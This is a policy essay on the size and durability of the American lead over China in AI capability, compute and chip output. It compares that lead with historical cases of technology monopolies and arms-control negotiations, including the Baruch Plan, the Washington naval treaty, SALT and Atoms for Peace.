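Estimates of the lead in compute differ partly because a chip's location, owner and user can be in three different countries. Epoch AI counted by location and found that, as of May 2025, about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, a fivefold lead. China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

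Another way to measure the lead is by who owns the chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* takes a Chinese share of about 11%, measured in gigawatts, from Epoch's data on chip owners. China's share of the actual computing is probably smaller, because a less efficient chip uses more electricity for the same work. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at roughly sevenfold in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The Institute for Progress estimates tenfold, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates sixteenfold in *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

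Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so an American promise about compute would mostly bind those five.

The US lead over China is larger in chip output than in installed capacity. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages leave out other Chinese chipmakers and Google's and Amazon's own chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls, but the other estimates also show the United States ahead.

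Memory supply is one reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made this year used Chinese-made memory, and that the rest used stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT and 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the kind of work. China can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, but an earlier Epoch AI comparison found that Huawei's connections between chips had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, though they were improving.

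A lead in compute can outlast a lead in capability because rivals can copy a method without gaining the hardware. Data centres go up fairly quickly. Finke cites build times of about four months for the fastest frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt facility. Filling them with good chips takes much longer for a country that can neither buy nor make those chips.

According to Stanford HAI (2026), the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If American compute grew at the same rate, a tenfold lead would mean China has about as much compute as the United States had 23 months ago. That gap is roughly three times as long as the lead in capability.

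Anthropic argues that extra compute should also widen the lead in capability, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. But in the British results up to mid-2026, the measured gap narrowed, so either the effect is slow or something has been offsetting it.

### How the follower catches up

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's shortage of compute alone should put it about 13 months behind, but they measure a gap of six and a half months. According to Epoch AI, companies with little compute can keep up by improving algorithms and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models.

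Distillation has drawn the most attention. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. 80,000 Hours cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

That estimate is sensitive to the count of chips. If a sixteenfold lead gives 13 months and a fourfold lead gives half that, each doubling adds a little over three months. A sevenfold lead would then predict about nine months, and distillation would have to explain only two or three of those months. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan also argued that distillation can improve a model only so far. He pointed to original work that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers recognise. Distillation probably accounts for a good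 part of the catching up, but stopping it would not immediately double the American lead.

Published research and open weights help everyone, including the leader. Chinese companies publish most of their best models, so American companies can study them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. If this continues, American companies will learn fewer methods from them, and outsiders will find it harder to measure the lead. Theft of model weights could also close the gap, and it could not be predicted from past trends.

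80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In January 2026, the US government allowed some chip sales to China, including the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips. The Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. The companies still needed computing power and bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the limits in the export rules.

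The H200 episode suggests that China might refuse an offer of chips in return for inspection. Chinese companies clearly want the chips, but their government may prefer a few years of chip shortages to long-term dependence on an American supplier.

Smuggling gets around licences. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, some with their Nvidia labels replaced by those of an invented brand. Smuggled chips can matter to a covert project even if they barely change the national totals.

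Renting is the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours, and most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. A treaty that counted only chips inside China would have missed those servers.

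### How the leader pulls away

Export controls work best when governments enforce them along the whole shipping route. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access targets the rental of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware cites press reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity and that Z.ai, the developer of GLM, has delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. These are early signs, and a delayed model may still be good. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei chips, so the controls could widen the lead for several years but weaken American leverage afterwards.

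Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure technology supply chains, could make controls harder to avoid. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. In November 2026, all six signed the San Francisco Declaration, along with the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA (2026) reports that the signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and protect ports, energy and computer networks.

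The Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, are not among the ten signatories. Neither is Malaysia, where Chinese companies rent much of their foreign compute. So the declaration adds less control over chips than one might expect from the number of signatories, although the United States has separate arrangements with some of these governments. When the group launched, the State Department said the group was not meant to isolate any country. China's foreign ministry responded to the November declaration by saying it opposes closed, exclusive groupings.

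Companies can also protect their advantage. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and developers now hide more of the reasoning their models produce before answering. According to Tom's Hardware, this has become a problem for DeepSeek. Better security would also protect model weights from theft.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen a lead, because the company with the better model would improve its next one faster, especially if it also had more chips for experiments. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 24-month lead would be far longer than any Epoch has measured since 2023, so it would depend on feedback from AI-assisted research, much better enforcement, or both. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends extending the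 American lead and also building a data centre that other countries could verify, to keep a deal possible.

If research sped up, a follower could also fall further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind the leader. When progress is 14 index points a year, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. If progress doubled in speed, the same lead would be about 16 points. Negotiators should therefore record each side's actual capabilities as well as the number of months between them.

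| Measure | United States compared with China | What it implies for a negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | Ahead by 7 months on average since 2023 (Epoch AI); 6 months for GLM-5.2 in mid-2026 (CAISI) | Talks could easily last longer than the lead, so terms should not depend on today's ranking. |
| Cyber capability | Ahead of GLM-5.2 by 4 months (CAISI), or of two Chinese models by 4 to 7 months (UK institute, cited by NDTV) | American leverage runs out sooner here, so limits on cyber capability should come early. |
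| Closed against open-weight models | Mostly American closed models ahead of mostly Chinese open ones by 4 months (Epoch AI) | A deal has to cover publication, or outsiders will soon have similar models. |
| Score on one test | Ahead by 3% on LiveBench in October 2026 (The Business Times) | China can cite this to deny that it is behind, but it is no basis for treaty terms. |
| Compute | Ahead sevenfold (Freedom Frequency) to sixteenfold (80,000 Hours) | The parties must first agree whether to count chips by location, owner or user. |
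| Chip output | Ahead about 50-fold (80,000 Hours); Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 (Anthropic) | This is the longest-lasting American advantage, but chips are useful in a bargain only if Beijing will accept them. |

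## Testing the idea against the American atomic monopoly, 1944 to 1949

In 1945 only the United States had an atomic bomb, so its lead was clear without a benchmark. American officials' estimates of how long the lead would last differed by a factor of five. Within a year of bombing Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its bombs under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

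### How long officials expected the monopoly to last

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime research, gave the shortest estimate. In September 1944 they wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came just under five years later.

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, took a similar view. They wrote in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, that the bomb could not remain an American secret for "more than a few years". They thought other countries might have bombs within ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They expected that, without effective international control, an arms race would start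 as soon as the United States revealed the weapon.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the American bomb, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build its own. He thought Soviet industry was too primitive, and in 1948 he compared the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The Soviet Union was poor, but its yearly output was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

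Groves also had a secret reason. He was trying to buy up the world's nuclear fuel for the United States and its allies, and in December 1945 he claimed that their joint trust controlled 97% of uranium output. He assumed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore and could not process it quickly. But a share of current output is a poor guide to how much a determined rival can mine. Estimates of the American lead in chip output have the same weakness, although lithography machines, unlike uranium, have to be manufactured.

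Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard thought that the Soviet Union could get good ore and build a bomb fairly soon. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules inside the project stifled their objections, and President Truman got his belief in a long monopoly directly from Groves. Officials also knew little about their own arsenal. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that required 196 bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

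Stimson's views show how much depended on these beliefs. In December 1944 he wanted a concession in return for atomic information, such as a more liberal Soviet government. In July 1945 he still wanted to force Moscow to liberalise before any cooperation. By September he had accepted that Moscow would not liberalise in exchange for cooperation, and he had become more worried about the bomb itself. He proposed asking the Soviet Union not to develop atomic weapons. In return, the United States and Britain would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Stimson put this to the Cabinet just before he retired. He had not worked out any safeguards or penalties, and some colleagues thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

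Secretary of State James Byrnes took a harder line until he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. He then adopted a plan by Bush that began with shared science, moved on to inspections and ended with the United States giving up its bombs. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada publicly committed to seeking international control. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Truman weakened his position by making the November commitment before he had obtained anything in return.

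### The Acheson–Lilienthal design

Byrnes then asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study safeguards. Its members included Bush and Conant, who had given the four-year estimate, and Groves, who had given the 20-year one. The committee appointed five consultants, with David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, as chairman. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the others the physics. After seven weeks, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what people now call the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

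The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work. Countries would promise not to build bombs but keep their own mines and reactors, and inspectors would check on them. The consultants unanimously concluded that this would fail, mainly for political and organisational reasons. Rival countries would still own plants they could convert to making bombs, and each country's fear that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat too.

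The technical problem was also hard, because peaceful and military nuclear work share many of the same steps. A reactor can produce both power and plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owner intended.

Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, and they would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a job, and without them the inspectors would soon fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of.

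Barnard and colleagues therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning either into a weapon. This covered mining and refining uranium, enriching it, producing plutonium in reactors, extracting that plutonium, and researching atomic explosives. Safe activities, which countries could keep, included using radioactive tracers in medicine and science and running small research reactors and some power reactors.

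The plan counted power reactors as safe only if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contained an added isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the isotope. They estimated that after diverting the fuel from one power reactor, a country might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs. Critics soon questioned whether denaturing would work. The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued less than two weeks after the plan was published, says that Groves had gathered leading project scientists to examine the method. Denaturing never became the reliable barrier the plan needed.

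Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority within the United Nations would do all the dangerous work. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, reactors and enrichment plants. It would lease denatured fuel to countries for their own reactors. It would also do research, including on explosives, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade its controls. The plan could rely on controlling raw materials because uranium was indispensable, occurred in rich deposits only under special geological conditions and had few other commercial uses.

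Under international ownership, any uranium mine that the Authority did not run would be illegal, so no one would need to guess what its owner meant to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues called such a mine a "red light". If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the country for access.

A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not expect United Nations guards to prevent this, but they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage by seizing its share. A seizure would warn the other countries, which would have similar plants within their own borders. A breakout, meaning an advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, would remain possible. But the others would have a longer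 response window, the time they have to act before they lose their position.

Until the system was complete, the United States would keep most of its advantage. It would reveal theory first, industrial know-how later and the construction of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed to discuss the plan could save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year effort. The committee also stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. Barnard and colleagues recognised that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but they left that order, which mattered most to Moscow, to the negotiators.

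### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, and he made important changes before presenting it to the Commission on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a proposal that reversed the order of its steps.

| Question | Baruch | Gromyko |
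|---|---|---|
| What comes first? | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When do the American bombs go? | At the end, once controls are in place | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who runs dangerous plants? | An international authority, though private firms would mine and refine | Each country |
| Who punishes a violation? | The other countries, swiftly and possibly with atomic weapons | Each country, under its own laws |
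| Does the Security Council veto apply? | Not to atomic matters | To all atomic matters |

American plans since Bush's had called for introducing international control in stages. Baruch insisted that the Soviet Union reveal its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then left the agreement with its bombs intact. Gromyko's terms were just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal within months, and a committee subject to a Soviet veto would have checked Soviet compliance.

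Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticised Baruch's plan on these grounds. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards: American ignorance of its atomic progress, and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium resources. He argued that the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which was probably the wrong issue. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could act against it, and even go to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to give way.

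In October 1946, a scientific committee reported on whether control was technically feasible (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). That month the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York sounding conciliatory, then denounced both the plan and Baruch at the General Assembly. In December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A control system without the Soviet Union had no purpose, so the vote was only an apparent victory for Baruch.

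The Security Council sent the matter back to the Commission in March 1947. As Wu recounts, the Commission issued a second report that September and admitted in a third, in May 1948, that it had reached a stalemate. By then even Oppenheimer had asked the American delegation to withdraw. The General Assembly wanted the discussions to continue, and they dragged on until November 1949.

Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Some policymakers had been so confident of the American lead that they had opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

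### What the lead did to each side

The monopoly gave the United States something to offer, but it also made a failure to reach a deal look tolerable. American troops were going home, and officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. They would not disarm until they knew that the controls worked. Many also believed that the United States could stay ahead in an arms race for decades. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his advisers preferred such a race to further concessions. If they had believed Bush and Conant's forecast, they would have had to compare a deal with about two more years of monopoly.

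The American plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspection while only the United States had the bomb. If the process stopped halfway, Moscow would have exposed its mines and laboratories and received little in return. Even if the process was completed, American engineers would have experience building a bomb that Soviet engineers lacked. The United States and its friends also dominated the United Nations. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that the United States would in practice run any controlling body.

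Soviet leaders could also fear that inspectors would choose targets for an American attack. Several American generals wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening war. The United States expected a strike to start a general war in which the Soviet army would overrun much of Europe. It also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. An international survey would have given it some of the target locations it lacked.

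The lead therefore made Washington unwilling to give up its bombs early and Moscow unwilling to open itself to inspection early. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal nuclear and conventional forces might have made a balanced bargain easier to find. That is plausible, but the Soviet bomb did not revive the Baruch Plan. The two countries did not sign agreements on strategic weapons until 1972, and those limited numbers without putting anything under international ownership. Waiting for equality also had a drawback, because by 1949 each government had a large programme to protect.

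### Could other terms have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of several obstacles would not have prevented it. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. The United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe and Iran. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

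This evidence is strong but has limits. Gromyko was speaking long after the events, historians have far fewer Soviet sources than American ones, and Stalin never received an offer that began with a halt to American bomb production.

Baruch's critics blamed his terms, and Wu also lists American inattention to Soviet requirements as a feature of the talks. But even without Baruch's changes, the United States would have given up its bombs last. When *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, first attacked the plan in detail, it concentrated on the stages, asking why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition. Washington could have offered to halt production on signature, or to begin with a survey of both countries. Stalin might well have refused, but his answer would have revealed more about his intentions than the vote did.

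Domestic politics explains much of the American offer. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. News of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 had just reduced public support for sharing anything. The scientists who favoured international control spent much of 1946 in the fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. A more generous plan might not have got through Congress. Stalin faced no such constraint, so domestic politics can't explain his refusal.

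The evidence for 1946 favours Zaidi and Dafoe. It is less clear that an agreement was already impossible in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Moscow about the project and begin talks before the bomb was built. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project since 1943, so telling Stalin about it would have taught him more about his allies' intentions than about physics. We can only guess whether that would have changed his mind.

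### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that the idea of international control of atomic energy got as far as it did. Within ten months of Hiroshima, it went from scientists' memoranda to an official American proposal. Some of its supporters cared mainly about American power, and they dropped the idea when the talks stalled. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise building a coalition that includes such people without relying on them, involving technical experts early, and preventing any one official from controlling the facts the way Groves did. They also suggest looking for officials who are about to leave office, as Stimson was, because such officials risk less by backing an unpopular idea. They caution that this is only one case and that a different shock could have changed its outcome.

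AI differs from atomic energy in several ways that affect whether a leader and a follower could agree.

In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the main plants, so it could have handed them over. Today companies own the frontier models and most of the chips, which makes agreement harder because Washington would have to control them before it could promise anything to Beijing. But the companies also sell their models, so outsiders can test them. This makes it harder for an official to impose a private estimate of the American lead, except where the best models are still unreleased.

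AI progress is continuous, whereas a country either had an atomic bomb or did not. A deal in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union without one. China already has capable AI models, so a limit would not shut it out in the same way, and the United States could give up part of its lead without giving up all of it. This makes a deal easier to reach, but it also makes violations harder to define and detect, because building a slightly better model causes no explosion that a foreign government can observe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and strike back. They see no obvious point at which more AI capability stops being useful, so neither side may ever feel that it has enough.

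**Dual use.** AI is already an important commercial technology, while atomic power was still a hope in 1946. A leader can therefore offer a follower benefits for joining, such as chips or access to models, that are worth much more than Stimson's promise to share peaceful uses. But governments will resist handing over a technology that their economies use every day. Safe AI is also hard to separate from dangerous AI. The nearest equivalent of denatured fuel is a model with safeguards, which can be removed just as denaturing could be reversed.

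AI chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because inspectors can count them and few factories make the best ones, whereas the Soviet Union could mine its own uranium. But chips have far more legitimate uses than uranium had in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was workable in theory because an unauthorised mine would have been illegal whatever its purpose. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues similarly bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Inside those facilities, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were computing. Technical monitoring would have to solve this problem of judging purpose, which was one reason Barnard and colleagues gave up on inspection alone.

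Everyone at the UN Atomic Energy Commission knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that was not enough to produce a treaty. A smaller AI accident may not be enough either. The most serious AI risks are still forecasts, and governments that disagree about them will also disagree about how much to give up.

**The length of the lead.** The UN Atomic Energy Commission took six months to reach its first vote after Baruch's speech, and almost two years to admit that it was deadlocked. At that pace, talks could outlast an American lead of six to eight months in publicly available AI models. A short lead should also make the leader more willing to agree, since it cannot count on the 20 years that Groves expected the atomic monopoly to last. But American officials would have to believe that the lead is short, and Anthropic's claim that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24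 months gives them a reason to wait.

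## Comparing other cases in which a leader limited or shared its technology

The Baruch Plan failed for several reasons, so it can't show by itself how a lead affects negotiations. The United States was also ahead in other technologies, and each time it had to decide whether to limit them, share them or press on. Useful points of comparison between the cases are how large the lead was, how long people expected it to last, what the leader gave up, what the others received, and what followed.

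### Battleships, 1921 to 1936

In 1921, both Britain and the United States could claim to lead in naval power. Britain had the strongest fleet at sea. Japanese delegates put the ratio of the existing British, American and Japanese fleets at 147:100:70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). But the United States had the larger economy and was building 15 capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The British Admiralty expected the United States to have 24 modern capital ships by 1928 and Britain to have 13, according to John Maurer in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, eds., 1994).

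The American lead depended largely on ships that had not been finished. President Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay to finish them, let alone maintain them, because voters wanted lower taxes. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to the collection, adds that Britain and Japan would probably have kept building too. If all three countries had completed their programmes, their total tonnages in 1928 would have been in a ratio of roughly 10 for the United States to 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan.

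Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by offering to scrap all 15 capital ships the United States was building, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. Under the offer, printed in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, the United States would give up about 846,000 tons, Britain about 583,000 and Japan about 449,000. None of the three countries would start a new capital ship for ten years, and their fleets would stay at a ratio of 5:5:3.

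The United States gave up less with its offer than those figures suggest. It did lose its expected advantage in modern ships, but its total tonnage was larger relative to Britain's and Japan's than it would have been if everyone had kept building. Without the treaty, Japan would have had 90% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, and Britain would have had slightly more than the United States instead of parity.

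Timing also helped. Maurer estimates that after another year of work, seven more of the American ships would have been over half finished and politically harder to scrap. Japan had already rushed to complete the battleship *Mutsu* and refused to give it up. To compensate, the United States finished two of its battleships and Britain built two new ones.

Britain had tried to negotiate in 1919, while it still led, when Prime Minister David Lloyd George twice sought a deal that would keep the Royal Navy ahead. The Americans refused. By 1921 the British expected to fall to third place in a race they could hardly afford, and they accepted equality with the United States. They also ended an alliance with Japan that Washington disliked. In return they avoided the race and kept the right to build as many cruisers as they wanted, which mattered to a country with long sea routes to defend.

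Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage, the share its navy thought it needed to win a war in the western Pacific. It accepted 60% after the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of that region. This limit covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a well-equipped port. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints an article by a critic who thought the Japanese had won "an unprecedented naval victory".

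The limits on battleships lasted until the mid-1930s, but competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, and all the main navies built more of them. A conference on cruisers failed in 1927, and another succeeded in 1930 only after Japan's prime minister overruled his naval staff. Japan's expansion in China and the Great Depression then destroyed the treaty's political basis. Meanwhile, Congress had not funded even the navy that the treaty allowed.

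Bruce Berkowitz, whom Maurer quotes, thinks the treaty may have been irrelevant because none of these governments would have spent the money anyway. Maurer replies that the British government had reluctantly decided to build, and that Harding had told a journalist that the United States would race if the others refused his offer. Maurer has the better evidence about what the governments intended, but neither he nor Harding could be sure that Congress would fund a race, and that doubt probably made the offer possible.

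### The first hydrogen-bomb test, 1952

Thirty years later, the American government could have held back before the Soviet Union caught up. It was preparing the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. In 1952 a State Department panel chaired by Oppenheimer considered asking for a postponement. Vannevar Bush, another member, took the case for postponement to Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State.

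Bush wanted time to seek an agreement that neither country would test such a bomb. He thought the agreement could be verified without inspections, the issue on which the Baruch Plan had foundered, because the explosions were too large to hide. The rule would also have been simple, unlike a tonnage ratio. In a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Paul Scharre argues that bans hold best when the line is simple and each side fears that the other will respond in kind.

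Delaying the hydrogen device test by a few months would have done the United States little harm. The device weighed about 80 tons, too heavy to use as a weapon, and officials expected to need around 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. But they did not know how far the Soviet programme had got, and they had no reason to think that Stalin would stop if they did. The United States exploded the device on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. Stalin died four months later, which nobody could have planned on, so a postponement would have let a new American president deal with new Soviet leaders.

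The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design in August 1953 and one comparable to the American design in November 1955, which by the second measure puts the American lead at three years. The American test may have shortened that lead. An article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the explosion could have shown Soviet scientists that the fuel had burned under strong compression, the essential secret of the design. British scientists learned this from the debris of the Soviet test in 1955. Soviet weapons designers later said they had got nothing useful from the American debris, so the claim remains uncertain. In any case, they learned from the test that a much more powerful design existed.

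The proposal's weakness is that nobody knows how Moscow would have answered. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building hydrogen bombs, and suggests that they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. That is optimistic given Stalin's record, but Bush was asking for much less than Baruch had, and Washington would have given up almost nothing by making an offer.

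### Multiple warheads and the SALT accords, 1972

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union did negotiate, but they left out the weapon in which the United States was furthest ahead, the missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Such a missile carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States first tested one in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970. The Soviet Union first tested its own in 1973, so the American lead was about five years.

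In 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a MIRV ban that suited its own position. The United States wanted to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. It had already been testing for almost two years, so the ban would have left the Soviet Union without a proven system. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let it catch up. The offers resembled those of Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, and neither side pressed for a compromise. American military planners valued MIRVs because they could get through Soviet missile defences and offset the growing number of Soviet missiles.

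The interim agreement signed in May 1972 froze missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 launchers to America's 1,710, but the United States had more than twice as many warheads. The Soviet Union could add MIRVs without breaking the agreement, and it did from the mid-1970s. Its missiles were larger and could carry more warheads each. By the end of the decade, American officials worried that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had MIRVs.

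Goldstein and Maurer contrast SALT, which let both countries deploy many new weapons, with the deep cuts of the 1922 naval treaty. But one part of the 1972 package, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, resembles the naval treaty. It limited each country to two missile-defence sites, in a field where Soviet leaders feared superior American technology. The American missile-defence programme had survived a Senate vote in 1969 by the narrowest possible margin. As in 1921, the United States gave up a possible advantage that Congress might not have funded, but kept the one it was already deploying.

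### Civilian atomic energy, 1953 to 1970

When President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain already had atomic bombs. He warned that other countries would eventually learn how to build them too. The United States still led in enriched uranium supply and much of reactor technology, but secrecy protected that lead less each year. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity.

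Congress changed the law in 1954 to let the government share reactor technology and fuel with other countries. The recipients promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and accepted checks. Molotov, again the Soviet foreign minister, objected with some justification that the programme would spread material usable in bombs. But the Soviet Union joined the negotiations and became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.

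The IAEA never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because governments preferred to supply their friends directly. Its inspections became more important. According to a 2019 account by Rosenthal and Stern, included in a compilation by AI Safety Fundamentals, these began with suppliers requiring inspection as a condition of sale. The IAEA checked only the reactor and material listed in the agreement, so a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors.

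In the 1950s India obtained a research reactor from Canada and the heavy water to run it from the United States. The conditions were weak, since India promised peaceful use but did not accept inspection. In 1974 it tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from that reactor. The supplying countries then agreed on common rules for exports. Rosenthal and Stern stress that export controls work only if all the main suppliers apply the same terms, since buyers will otherwise go to the least demanding one.

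The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, extended inspection to all nuclear material in countries that promised not to build bombs. In return, these countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of talks on disarmament. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs. It therefore limited other countries while requiring little of the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted much of it together during the Cold War.

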